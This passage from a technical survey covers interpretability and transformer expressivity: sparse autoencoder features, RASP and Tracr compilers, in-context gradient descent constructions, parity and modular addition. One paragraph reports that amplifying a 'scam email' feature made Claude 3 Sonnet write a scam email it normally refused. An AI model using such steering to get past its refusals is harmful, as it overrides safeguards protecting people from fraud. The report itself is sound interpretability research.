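v̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(v)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, c is a constant vector and fᵢ(v), the output of a ReLU unit, is the strength of feature i. The training loss combines the squared error of v̂ with a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero.

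Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the dictionary's features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did.

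Many of the features were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. The model normally refused to write an email asking someone to send money, but it wrote one when the researchers set a "scam email" feature to ten times its usual maximum. This is good evidence that some directions in a production model have a recognisable meaning and affect its output.

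Finding meaningful directions that can steer the model is weaker evidence that it stores millions of features in superposition. Templeton and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary in advance, so they partly decided the number of directions. They also assumed superposition from the start, which is why they used a dictionary larger than the number of dimensions. A model with fewer features than dimensions would also have meaningful directions, and researchers could steer it in the same way. The method also assumes that features are directions, which is not true of some small recurrent networks. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary is incomplete and that they have no ground truth to check a dictionary against.

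A useful control for the claim that training created the features is to fit the same kind of autoencoder to a transformer with random weights. If such a transformer has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each token starts as a random vector of 1,000 numbers, there are fifty times as many tokens as dimensions. The vectors are nearly perpendicular and only one token is present at each position, so the transformer has very sparse features in superposition before any training. An autoencoder could recover a feature for the token "bridge", and its most strongly activating examples would look interpretable, although the structure would have come from the text and the random vectors rather than from training.

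A fair test would therefore score both models the same way and attribute only the difference to training. Templeton and colleagues instead compare the features with single neurons in the trained model, which tests whether the dictionary is easier to interpret than the neurons. Some of their other results are harder to attribute to the input text alone. A random transformer has no sensible behaviour to steer, and it is hard to see why it would represent a photograph of a bridge similarly to the words for it. These findings are better evidence of learned features than a list of interpretable examples, though they don't establish how many features share the available dimensions.

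Measurements of whole models can test more directly whether they pack features this way. In the toy model, once every feature has a direction, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. Guo and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found the same relation in open-source language models. Comparing a predicted curve with measurements of trained models is a stricter test than checking whether the toy and trained models both contain polysemantic neurons, but other mechanisms might also produce an inverse relation.

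Steering experiments also suggest that the directions for different concepts overlap. Ivanov and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening one concept in a language model unintentionally changed others. To interpret these side effects, a researcher would still have to find out why the directions overlap. Unrelated features might share space because they seldom occur together, or the concepts might be related, like the days of the week, in which case changing one ought to affect the others.

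## Transformer weights written by hand

Templeton and colleagues had no ground truth to check their dictionary against. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a network's weights themselves, as in the nine-number XOR network. Even a small transformer has too many weights to choose one at a time, so researchers write a short program and use a compiler to translate it into weights. They then know the transformer's algorithm exactly, and the compiled network proves that a transformer can represent it.

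### A programming language for attention

To mix information between positions, an attention layer first computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the vector at each position, each by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how much position i should take from position j. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

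aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ).

Position i then receives the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer usually has several heads, which do this side by side with different matrices.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every RASP variable is a sequence with one entry per position.

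| RASP operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | Give the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2, ...) | Input vectors |
| Elementwise operations | Apply the same function at each position | Feedforward layer |
| `select` | Compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition | Attention scores |
| `aggregate` | Averages a sequence over the marked positions | Weighted average of values |
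| `selector_width` | Counts the marked positions | Attention and feedforward layers together |

This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions. For the input x, a, c, x this gives:

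| Token | `is_x` | Entries averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that the language allows only operations that can run in parallel.

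### From the program to the weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but did not produce the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces them. The compiler lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. It turns each elementwise operation into a feedforward block and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It then arranges the blocks and heads in layers so that each comes after those it depends on. It gives every variable its own directions in the vector at each position, all perpendicular to one another, and fills in the weight matrices.

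In the compiled version of the program above, each position has a vector of 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input: one for each possible token, one for each possible position, and one that is always 1. The other two start at zero and will hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The network has four layers because the architecture has to alternate between attention and feedforward layers, starting with attention, but two of them do nothing. The first feedforward layer writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer averages it and writes `frac_prevs`.

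At the third token, this attention layer should put a weight of 1/3 on each of the first three tokens and zero on the fourth. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so Tracr scores marked positions 1 and the others 0, and multiplies all scores by 100. An unmarked position then gets e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, times the weight of a marked one.

Softmax weights must add up to 1 even when the program marks no position. Tracr handles this with a special token at the start of the input, which has a score of ½ before scaling. This token gets almost all the weight if no other position scores 1, and almost none otherwise.

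The start token also makes counting possible. If a head gives a score of 1 to w positions and to the start token, each of them gets a weight of 1/(w + 1). If the start token has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, the head outputs z = 1/(w + 1), and a feedforward layer can recover the count as w = 1/z − 1. For example, to count how often "l" occurs in "hello", the head outputs 1/3 and the feedforward layer turns this into 2.

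A RASP program can mark the positions that meet condition A or condition B, but an attention head usually cannot. Adding the scores for A and B gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After scaling, a position that meets both conditions gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a position that meets one, although the two should get equal weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other way of scoring the two conditions in a single head solves this. Tracr therefore rejects such programs, so the programmer first has to define a new variable for each pair of values, which takes far more dimensions.

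### Loops and shorter rule lists

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. The repeated layer acts as a loop, which can run for longer on longer inputs.

Their program for parity, which outputs 1 for odd and 0 for even, shows how the loop works. Each position starts with its own bit as its running parity, and only the first position counts as finished. In each pass, an attention head fetches the running parity of the position to the left. If that neighbour has finished and the current position has not, the feedforward layer combines the two parities with XOR and marks the current position as finished. For the input 1, 0, 1 the running parities change as follows:

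| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (finished) | 0 | 1 |
| After one pass | 1 | 1 (finished) | 1 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 0 (finished) |

The last entry is 0 because the input has an even number of ones. An input of N bits takes N − 1 passes.

ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with rules. When a feedforward layer depends on several variables, Tracr's table needs an entry for every combination of their values, but an ALTA rule includes only the relevant variables. This made it possible to compile a program for SCAN, a benchmark where the task is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program parses the command into a tree and then reads the actions off the tree. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its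 feedforward layer. The network needs up to 512 layers and solves every example in the benchmark.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

People can also write attention weights directly, without a compiler. The best-known example is a how-possibly explanation of in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) found weights with which a single attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples.

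Suppose that the prompt contains N examples, each an input x with a target y, and that the task is to fit a linear model y = Wx. The loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from W₀, a gradient step of size η changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)xᵢ.

In the construction, each token contains both x and y. The query and the key are both x, and the value is W₀x − y, the starting model's error on that example. The layer uses the scores directly, without softmax, and multiplies the result by η/N. It therefore adds the following to the y-entry of token j:

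(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢxⱼ = −ΔW xⱼ.

With two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4, the gradient step is

ΔW = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2.

The new weight is 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The attention layer receives the question as the token (3, 0). The query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are −2 and −4, so the layer adds

0.2 × (−2×1×3 − 4×2×3) = −6

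to the y-entry. A final multiplication by −1 gives 6. Both calculations amount to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) × 3 in a different order. Gradient descent first adds up the examples to get a weight and then multiplies by 3, whereas attention multiplies each example by 3 and then adds them up. The layer never stores the new weight anywhere.

The layer also replaces each example's target with the remaining error, so a second layer can take another gradient step. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer predicts 3 and leaves errors of 1 and 2. An identical second layer adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) × 3 = 1.5, bringing the prediction to 4.5. Two ordinary gradient steps give the same prediction, since they move the weight from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5.

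The construction makes three convenient assumptions. It leaves out softmax, puts each input and its target in the same token, and computes keys and values only from the examples, not from the question. Softmax would change the output considerably. With the same queries and keys, it would average the targets 2 and 4 with weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, giving 3.9.

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) extended the result to nonlinear attention. If the attention function is a kernel, a kind of similarity measure, each layer performs a gradient step on the predicted function itself, so each example changes the prediction mostly for inputs similar to its own.

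von Oswald and colleagues also showed that an extra attention layer can copy each target into the token that contains its input, so the prompt need not supply them together. With or without such extensions, as Cheng and colleagues point out, it is often unclear whether training finds the constructed weights.

### What a construction proves

A construction refutes the claim that an architecture cannot do something. Transformers had done badly on some versions of SCAN, and one explanation was that the architecture could not represent a general solution. The ALTA program rules this out for transformers with 512 layers, but a transformer with six layers may still be unable to represent any solution to SCAN. Anyone who uses a construction to argue about a particular trained model therefore has to consider the construction's size.

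A construction puts an upper bound on the resources a task requires. If a program compiles to two layers with one head each, then that many are enough, though a better construction may need less. Akyürek and colleagues built a step of gradient descent from several transformer layers, including feedforward ones, while von Oswald and colleagues needed only one layer of attention, although they had to leave out softmax.

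The bounds from compilers can be loose. Weiss and colleagues wrote a two-layer program for sorting, but the one-layer transformers they trained on the task averaged 99% accuracy. There were only 100 possible tokens, so a network could count how often each occurred and work out the sorted sequence from the counts. Their method gives no bound on the width of the vectors. Tracr gives one, but it is loose because every variable keeps its own dimensions throughout the network. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compressed the 14 dimensions of the "x" counter to six without losing performance.

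Proving that a task needs at least a certain number of layers requires a different kind of argument, one that covers all possible weights. Weiss and colleagues tried to derive one from their sorting program. Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes on the order of n log n comparisons, and ordinary attention can sort a sequence of any length in a fixed number of layers. They concluded that forms of attention that compare fewer pairs of positions must lose some ability. This is plausible, but it depends on an unlimited supply of different tokens, because a fixed set of tokens can be sorted by counting, without any comparisons. It also assumes that the feedforward layers can't make up for the missing comparisons.

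### How precision and length change the answer

The counting head outputs 1/(w + 1), and the next layer turns this back into w. With exact arithmetic, this works for any count. If the network rounds every number to three decimal places, however, 1/41 and 1/42 both become 0.024, so counts of 40 and 41 give the same result. For counts of 2,000 or more, the output rounds to zero, and the next layer would have to divide by zero.

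The factor of 100 in Tracr's scores also matters more as the text gets longer. With a factor of 10, an unmarked position gets about 0.000045 times the weight of a marked one. If the program marks one position out of 100, that position still gets more than 99% of the weight. If it marks one out of 100,000, that position gets only 18%, because the unmarked positions together outweigh it. Tests on short texts would therefore not reveal that the attention head fails on long ones.

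Theorists usually ask what a transformer can compute on inputs of every length n, and let some resources grow with n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises the main cases. If a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, it cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs, and it can compute only functions in AC⁰. These are the functions that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute without becoming impractically large. Parity is not in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, transformers can compute some functions in a larger class, TC⁰, as *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains. TC⁰ circuits can also use majority-vote gates, which lets them compute parity.

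The answer to "can a transformer compute parity?" therefore depends on what the question holds fixed:

| Bits per number | Layers | Parity of inputs of every length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Impossible |
| Growing with the length | Fixed | Possible, by a construction of Chiang and Cholak |
| Fixed | Growing with the length | Possible, by a looped ALTA program |

These results are consistent with one another, but someone who quotes only the top row would conclude that transformers cannot compute parity, and someone who quotes only the middle row, that they can.

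The type of attention can reverse a result in the same way. Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with hard attention, where each head attends to a single position, cannot recognise correctly nested brackets of two types. Weiss and colleagues then wrote a RASP program that recognises nested brackets of any number of types with a fixed number of layers and heads. RASP allows a head to average over many positions, so it can count brackets, as long as the counts stay exact for inputs of any length.

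It is unclear which assumption best describes an actual model. For a text of n = 1,000,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so 16-bit numbers are close to logarithmic precision. But a model's numbers do not get longer when its input does, which favours fixed precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* calls logarithmic precision a common choice. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* prefers fixed precision with growing width, because developers have been making models larger while storing their numbers at lower precision. Both assumptions are reasonable idealisations, but a theorem that holds under only one of them is weak evidence about a particular model.

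Several recent papers address arithmetic explicitly. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) considers transformers that keep q decimal places and treat any number above 10^q as infinite. It proves that they are not Turing complete, so they cannot carry out every possible computation, whereas many idealised networks can. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) argues that precision is fundamental and that earlier impossibility proofs treated it as a technicality. For the task of checking whether two strings are equal, it gives both an impossibility proof and a construction that works with careful low-precision arithmetic. The construction also required changing the input representation to suit the number format. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) warns that many existing results depend on the exact arithmetic they assume.

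Compiled networks also depend on assumptions about the architecture. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), RASP and Tracr assume feedforward layers with biases, a separate code for each absolute position, and no normalization. Many current language models meet none of these assumptions, so Tracr's weights would not work in them unchanged. Normalization, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so a stored 1/3 would change depending on what else the vector contained. These obstacles can be overcome, since the same paper describes a way to compile exact circuits into an existing language model without any training.

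### Compiled networks as test objects

Because researchers know a compiled network's algorithm, they can use the network to test interpretability methods, which are used to work out how trained networks operate. If a method is meant to find which heads matter for a task, a researcher can run it on the compiled "x" counter and check whether it picks out the head that computes the fraction and ignores the layer that does nothing. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr largely for this purpose, and Conmy and colleagues soon used it to test an automatic method for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task.

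Compiled networks may be too easy a test for interpretability methods. Every variable in a Tracr network has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a person can often read the algorithm from the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks use only hard attention, often have more layers than they need, and have much wider vectors than usual. They also cannot represent the graded probabilities that language models give to possible next tokens. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method that fails the test is suspect, though they point out that some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have.

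Compiled networks are useful because researchers know how they work, but making them more realistic can undo that. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting network, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original ones. The original network stored each token's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. The RASP program therefore no longer reliably described what the network did, even though the researchers had trained only the compression matrix.

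*InterpBench* (2024) offers a better compromise, with 85 transformers trained to follow the circuits of Tracr networks. The training replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, and rewards the network if its output changes as the compiled network's would. The trained networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. The extra heads can lie outside the circuit, so researchers can tell when a method for finding circuits includes too much. Another network in the collection follows a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2, an early language model.

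This makes the weights more like those of trained models, but nearly all the algorithms are still short programs that a person wrote. A method could recover all of them and still miss an algorithm that no programmer would have thought of.

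## What training finds where a hand-written solution exists

Hand-written weights prove that an architecture can solve a task. Researchers test whether training arrives at the same solution by training the architecture on that task and comparing the result with the written weights. For in-context linear regression, the trained and hand-written solutions nearly match. For parity, training usually fails to find a solution that works on long inputs. For modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, training finds more than one kind of solution.

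### In-context regression: a near match

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax and compared it with their hand-written layer, which performs one gradient step on the examples in the prompt. Each training prompt contained ten examples of a new random linear function with ten inputs, followed by a question. The hand-written layer had one adjustable number, the step size, which they tuned on 10,000 such tasks.

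The two layers made almost identical predictions on new tasks, and their sensitivities (how much a prediction changes with each input of the question) also agreed closely. But different calculations can give the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also averaged the two sets of weights and tested the result. Averaging two good networks usually gives a bad one, as in the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², unless their weights are already close. After a correction for scale, the averaged attention layer had the same loss as both originals. The correction is harmless because doubling one of the layer's matrices and halving another leaves its output unchanged.

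This is convincing evidence of a match, although such a simple layer has few other ways to make the same predictions. If two such layers make the same predictions on every regression prompt with several inputs, the weights behind those predictions must be the same up to scale. It was still unclear why the best predictions a single layer can make should come from a gradient step.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that they do. The global minimum for one linear layer is a single *preconditioned* gradient step, which uses a different step size for each direction of the input. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance λᵢ in direction i, and the prompt has n examples, the best step size in that direction is

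1 / [((n + 1)/n)λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ].

If all d variances equal 1, this becomes n/(n + d + 1) in every direction, which is ordinary gradient descent. With ten examples and ten inputs, the step size is 10/21. The expected squared error is 11/21, or 52%, of the error from always predicting zero, even though ten exact examples determine the function completely. So the trained layer matches the best that one linear layer can do, which is not very good. Ahn and colleagues report that another group soon proved that gradient descent converges to this minimum.

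von Oswald and colleagues also tested both layers on inputs from a wider range than in training. Their errors grew in the same way. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared algorithm than shared successes, because any two correct methods agree wherever both succeed.

### Deeper networks and training guarantees

Trained networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. To account for this, von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++. Before each step, it replaces every input x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and γ is 0.1, they become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so a single step size suits both directions better.

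GD++ matched the deeper networks closely, but this is weaker evidence than the one-layer match. For five layers, GD++ needed a separate step size and γ at each layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss. With softmax and normalization restored, the agreement was worse than in the linear networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that when all input directions have equal variance, an algorithm of the GD++ type corresponds to a critical point of the loss. A critical point need not be a minimum, but in their three-layer experiments the loss at such points was close to zero.

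Some recent theorems cover training itself. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) let a one-layer transformer write down successive estimates of the linear function before giving its final one. They proved that gradient flow reaches weights that perform many gradient steps in a row. The theorem assumes linear attention, Gaussian data, the exact average loss and starting weights that are zero outside the blocks the hand-written solution uses. The training sequences also contain the correct result of every gradient step, so the transformer learns to imitate gradient descent, which is much easier than discovering it from questions and answers.

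Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, study other tasks in which a fixed "teacher" model produces the targets, such as averaging the tokens at fixed positions. They prove that a one-layer transformer recovers the teacher's weights and that its excess loss after T training steps is proportional to 1/T. This transformer does use softmax, but its attention depends only on position, its inputs are Gaussian and all its weights start at zero.

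### Do language models do the same?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that a transformer can perform gradient steps on its prompt, but doubt that language models do so. Language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, whereas the transformers in the regression experiments were trained only on regression prompts and then tested on the same skill.

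Shen and colleagues also find the hand-written weights implausible. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the model's real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weak, because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate all the vectors in the hand-written network and adjust its weights to match, it does the same calculation with hardly any zeros. Their stronger objection is that the construction uses a fixed weight to divide by the number of examples, but a language model has to handle prompts with any number of examples.

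Shen and colleagues' strongest argument is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, whereas a gradient step on all of them adds up their contributions, so order makes no difference. When they gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably. The variation was greater than when they trained the model on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common methods in which order can matter. In-context learning therefore can't be exactly equivalent to a gradient step on all the examples, but such a step could still be one part of what the model does, alongside other calculations that depend on order.

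In their main experiment, they put one to eight labelled examples from one of four text-classification datasets into the prompt. They also trained the model on the same examples for 200 passes, adjusting either all its weights or only the value matrix of one layer. They then compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed these tokens less than replacing the prompt with training did. Prompting was also usually more accurate than training. After training on eight examples, the model classified 42% of the news items in one dataset correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%.

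These results are strong evidence that giving a model examples in its prompt is not equivalent to training it on them. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis that the gradient step improves a small linear model implicit in the network's activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all the possible sub-models, and that the universal equivalence they argue against may be too strong a claim. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their linear results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. It is still not known whether language models perform anything like a gradient step on their prompts.

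### Parity: a solution that training misses

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives hand-written weights for a two-layer transformer that computes the parity of inputs of any length. Let k be the number of ones and n the number of tokens, including a start token.

1. The first attention layer averages the bits, which gives k/n.
2. At each position i, a feedforward layer computes relu(k − i − 1) − 2 relu(k − i) + relu(k − i + 1), divided by n. The result is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so it marks position k.
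3. The second attention layer has one head that favours odd positions and one that favours even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

The network answered correctly on all the strings tested, with lengths of up to 1,000. But for strings of even length n, the size of its output is only 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. At n = 1,000, the network gives the right answer a probability of at most about 0.5000005. Hahn had already proved that in a softmax transformer without layer normalization, changing one bit changes the output by at most the order of 1/n. Layer normalization can magnify this small difference into a confident answer.

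Chiang and Cholak could not train transformers to learn parity, and other researchers had the same difficulty. When training succeeds on short strings, the learned solution fails on longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read a string one token at a time, learn parity easily and still work on longer strings. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another construction, with three layers, but the existence of a solution doesn't explain why training fails to find it. The earlier gradient argument about random parities doesn't explain it either, because that argument averages over hidden subsets of the bits, and here the subset is always the whole string.

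Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to average sensitivity. For a function with yes-or-no answers, this is the number of bits that would each reverse the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. With n bits, it equals n for parity, grows like √n for majority vote and stays at 1 for a function that returns the first bit. With three bits, the values are 3, 1.5 and 1.

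They proved that a transformer that is very sensitive to its input must also be very sensitive to its weights. Suppose that its outputs are +1 or −1, and that we move all its weights a small fixed distance in a random direction. On long enough inputs, the output then changes by an average squared amount of at least roughly

(average sensitivity)/n.

The theorem requires vectors with more than 12 entries for every layer of the network, and the exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks rapidly as the vectors get wider. For parity, the ratio is 1 however small the change in the weights, provided the inputs are long enough, while for the other two functions the ratio approaches zero.

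The hand-written network's answer depends on a difference on the order of 1/n². When layer normalization magnifies this difference, it also magnifies any error introduced by a small change in the weights. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the measured sharpness of the trained solutions rose with string length for parity but hardly changed for majority vote.

This is a good explanation, but it does not prove that training must fail, because the theorem describes the solutions and not the path that training takes. The explanation fits the fact that gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. It also fits the effect of chain of thought. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each new entry depends on only two earlier values. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), this greatly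 reduces the sharpness, and chain of thought helps with parity in practice. But writing out the steps also gives the network the intermediate answers during training, which might help whether or not the minimum is sharp. The same paper identifies multiplication and finding a median as other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length.

### Training on each step of a parity program

Shaw and colleagues used their ALTA compiler to investigate where training goes wrong. They compiled three parity programs and recorded the variables before and after each layer. They then trained the feedforward layers to reproduce each step, leaving the other weights as compiled. They trained on strings of at most 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40 bits.

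Two of the programs pass a running parity along the string, one position per layer. One finds the neighbouring bit by its absolute position, such as "position 7", and the other by its relative position, "one to the left". The third program counts the 1s with a single attention head and then looks up whether the count is odd.

| Training | Longer strings, familiar number of ones | Longer strings, more ones than in training |
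|---|---|---|
| Each step, absolute positions | Fails | Fails |
| Each step, relative positions | Works | Works |
| Each step, counting | Works | Fails |
| Only inputs and answers | Works to some extent | Fails |

Shaw and colleagues can predict the first three rows without training anything. They delete every rule and condition that a program does not need for the training strings, then test what is left. For example, no training string contains 21 ones, so the counting program loses its rule for 21. They also proved that if a program contains unnecessary rules or conditions, some of the compiled feedforward weights can change without affecting any result on the training data. Fitting the training data therefore does not require setting those weights correctly.

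This adds a cause missing from Hahn and Rofin's account, since short strings alone don't determine what a network should do with 21 ones. But the same short strings were enough to learn the relative-position program when training included its steps. The attention weights were correct from the start, so this shows only that the feedforward layers can learn the rules they need from short strings.

Networks trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the counting program. In its reduced form, that program has 31 rules, compared with 7 for the relative-position program, but it needs only one layer. Training may favour solutions with few layers over solutions with few rules. The only evidence for this is the networks' behaviour, since Shaw and colleagues did not establish that the networks really count. Similarly, on the SCAN benchmark, the reduced program solved the hardest test sets perfectly,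 whereas networks trained in the ordinary way generalized poorly, even with 256 layers in each half.

### Modular addition: more than one algorithm

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a clock face, where p = 12, the sum of 9 and 5 is 2. Researchers often study this task because networks can fit the training examples long before they generalize. This delay is known as grokking, and its cause is disputed.

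Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave exact weights for a network with one hidden layer and a squared activation function. For inputs a and b, each hidden unit computes

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ))²,

where the frequency ω is a multiple of 2π/p and the phases φ and ψ differ from unit to unit. The score for a possible answer c multiplies this by cos(ωc + φ + ψ). With many units and random phases, nearly everything cancels when we multiply out and add up, and what remains is proportional to

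cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the correct answer. Summing it over the frequencies 2π/p, 4π/p, …, 2π(p − 1)/p gives p − 1 for the correct answer and −1 for every other answer. Gromov also presented evidence that ordinary gradient descent finds periodic weights of this form.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, started instead from a trained network, a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, and worked out its algorithm. The network represented the inputs a and b by sines and cosines at a few frequencies ω, multiplied these to obtain the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), and scored each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)). Removing one of these frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing the other frequencies did not raise it.

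Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar transformers can learn a different algorithm. They call the one that Nanda and colleagues described the clock, because it adds angles. The other, the pizza, starts from the midpoint between two points on a circle, one at angle ωa and one at angle ωb. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle ω(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| from the centre. ReLU units can compute absolute values, and |cos(u/2)| − |sin(u/2)| is close to cos u. The network can therefore give each answer a score of approximately

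|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c)).

On a clock face, 9 and 5 are 120 degrees apart, so the first factor is 0.5 and the correct answer gets half the maximum score. But 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. A pizza network needs several frequencies so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those whose attention simply averaged the two inputs learned the pizza. Gromov's network helps to explain why such a small change matters. If a and b have the same phase in every unit, as they must when a network only averages their vectors, the score becomes

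cos²(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which has the same weakness for opposite numbers as the pizza.

At a coarse level, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, because both place the numbers on circles and favour answers c for which cos(ω(a + b − c)) is large. They calculate that score differently. Someone who had seen only the circles in a pizza network might well have concluded that it used the clock algorithm.

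### Which evidence separates the possibilities

Test accuracy cannot distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. Addition modulo 59, which Zhong and colleagues used, has only 3,481 possible inputs, and networks of both kinds can get all of them right. The inputs can't be made longer to see whether one algorithm fails. Parity can be tested on longer strings, and these reveal differences that don't show up on short ones.

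Comparing weights works only where the data determine them. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on images of handwritten digits to imitate the first layer of another network. Its attention pattern matched the one it was meant to learn, except in the top and bottom rows of the image. The patches in those rows are mostly blank, so it hardly matters how the network attends to them, and the mismatch is not evidence that it learned a different algorithm.

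Removing an important frequency can show that a network relies on it, but this would damage both a clock network and a pizza network, so it doesn't show which one the network is. A better test is to change a − b while keeping a + b fixed. The score for the correct answer should then stay the same in a clock network but rise and fall in a pizza network.

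## Constructed cases that defeat generalization bounds and sharpness measures

A transformer that gets every short parity string right can still fail on longer ones. A perfect fit to the training data doesn't guarantee success on new examples even when they come from the same source, because a large network can fit random labels perfectly by memorising them. On real data, however, large networks usually have a small generalization gap. Some theorists try to explain this by proving upper bounds on the gap. Others look at the loss near the point where training stops, and conjecture that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. Researchers have constructed small cases that seriously challenge both explanations.

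### One bound for a whole class of functions

For a function fixed in advance, the error on 10,000 random examples is within two percentage points of the test error with probability above 99.9%. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained network's error on its training examples, because the network was fitted to those examples.

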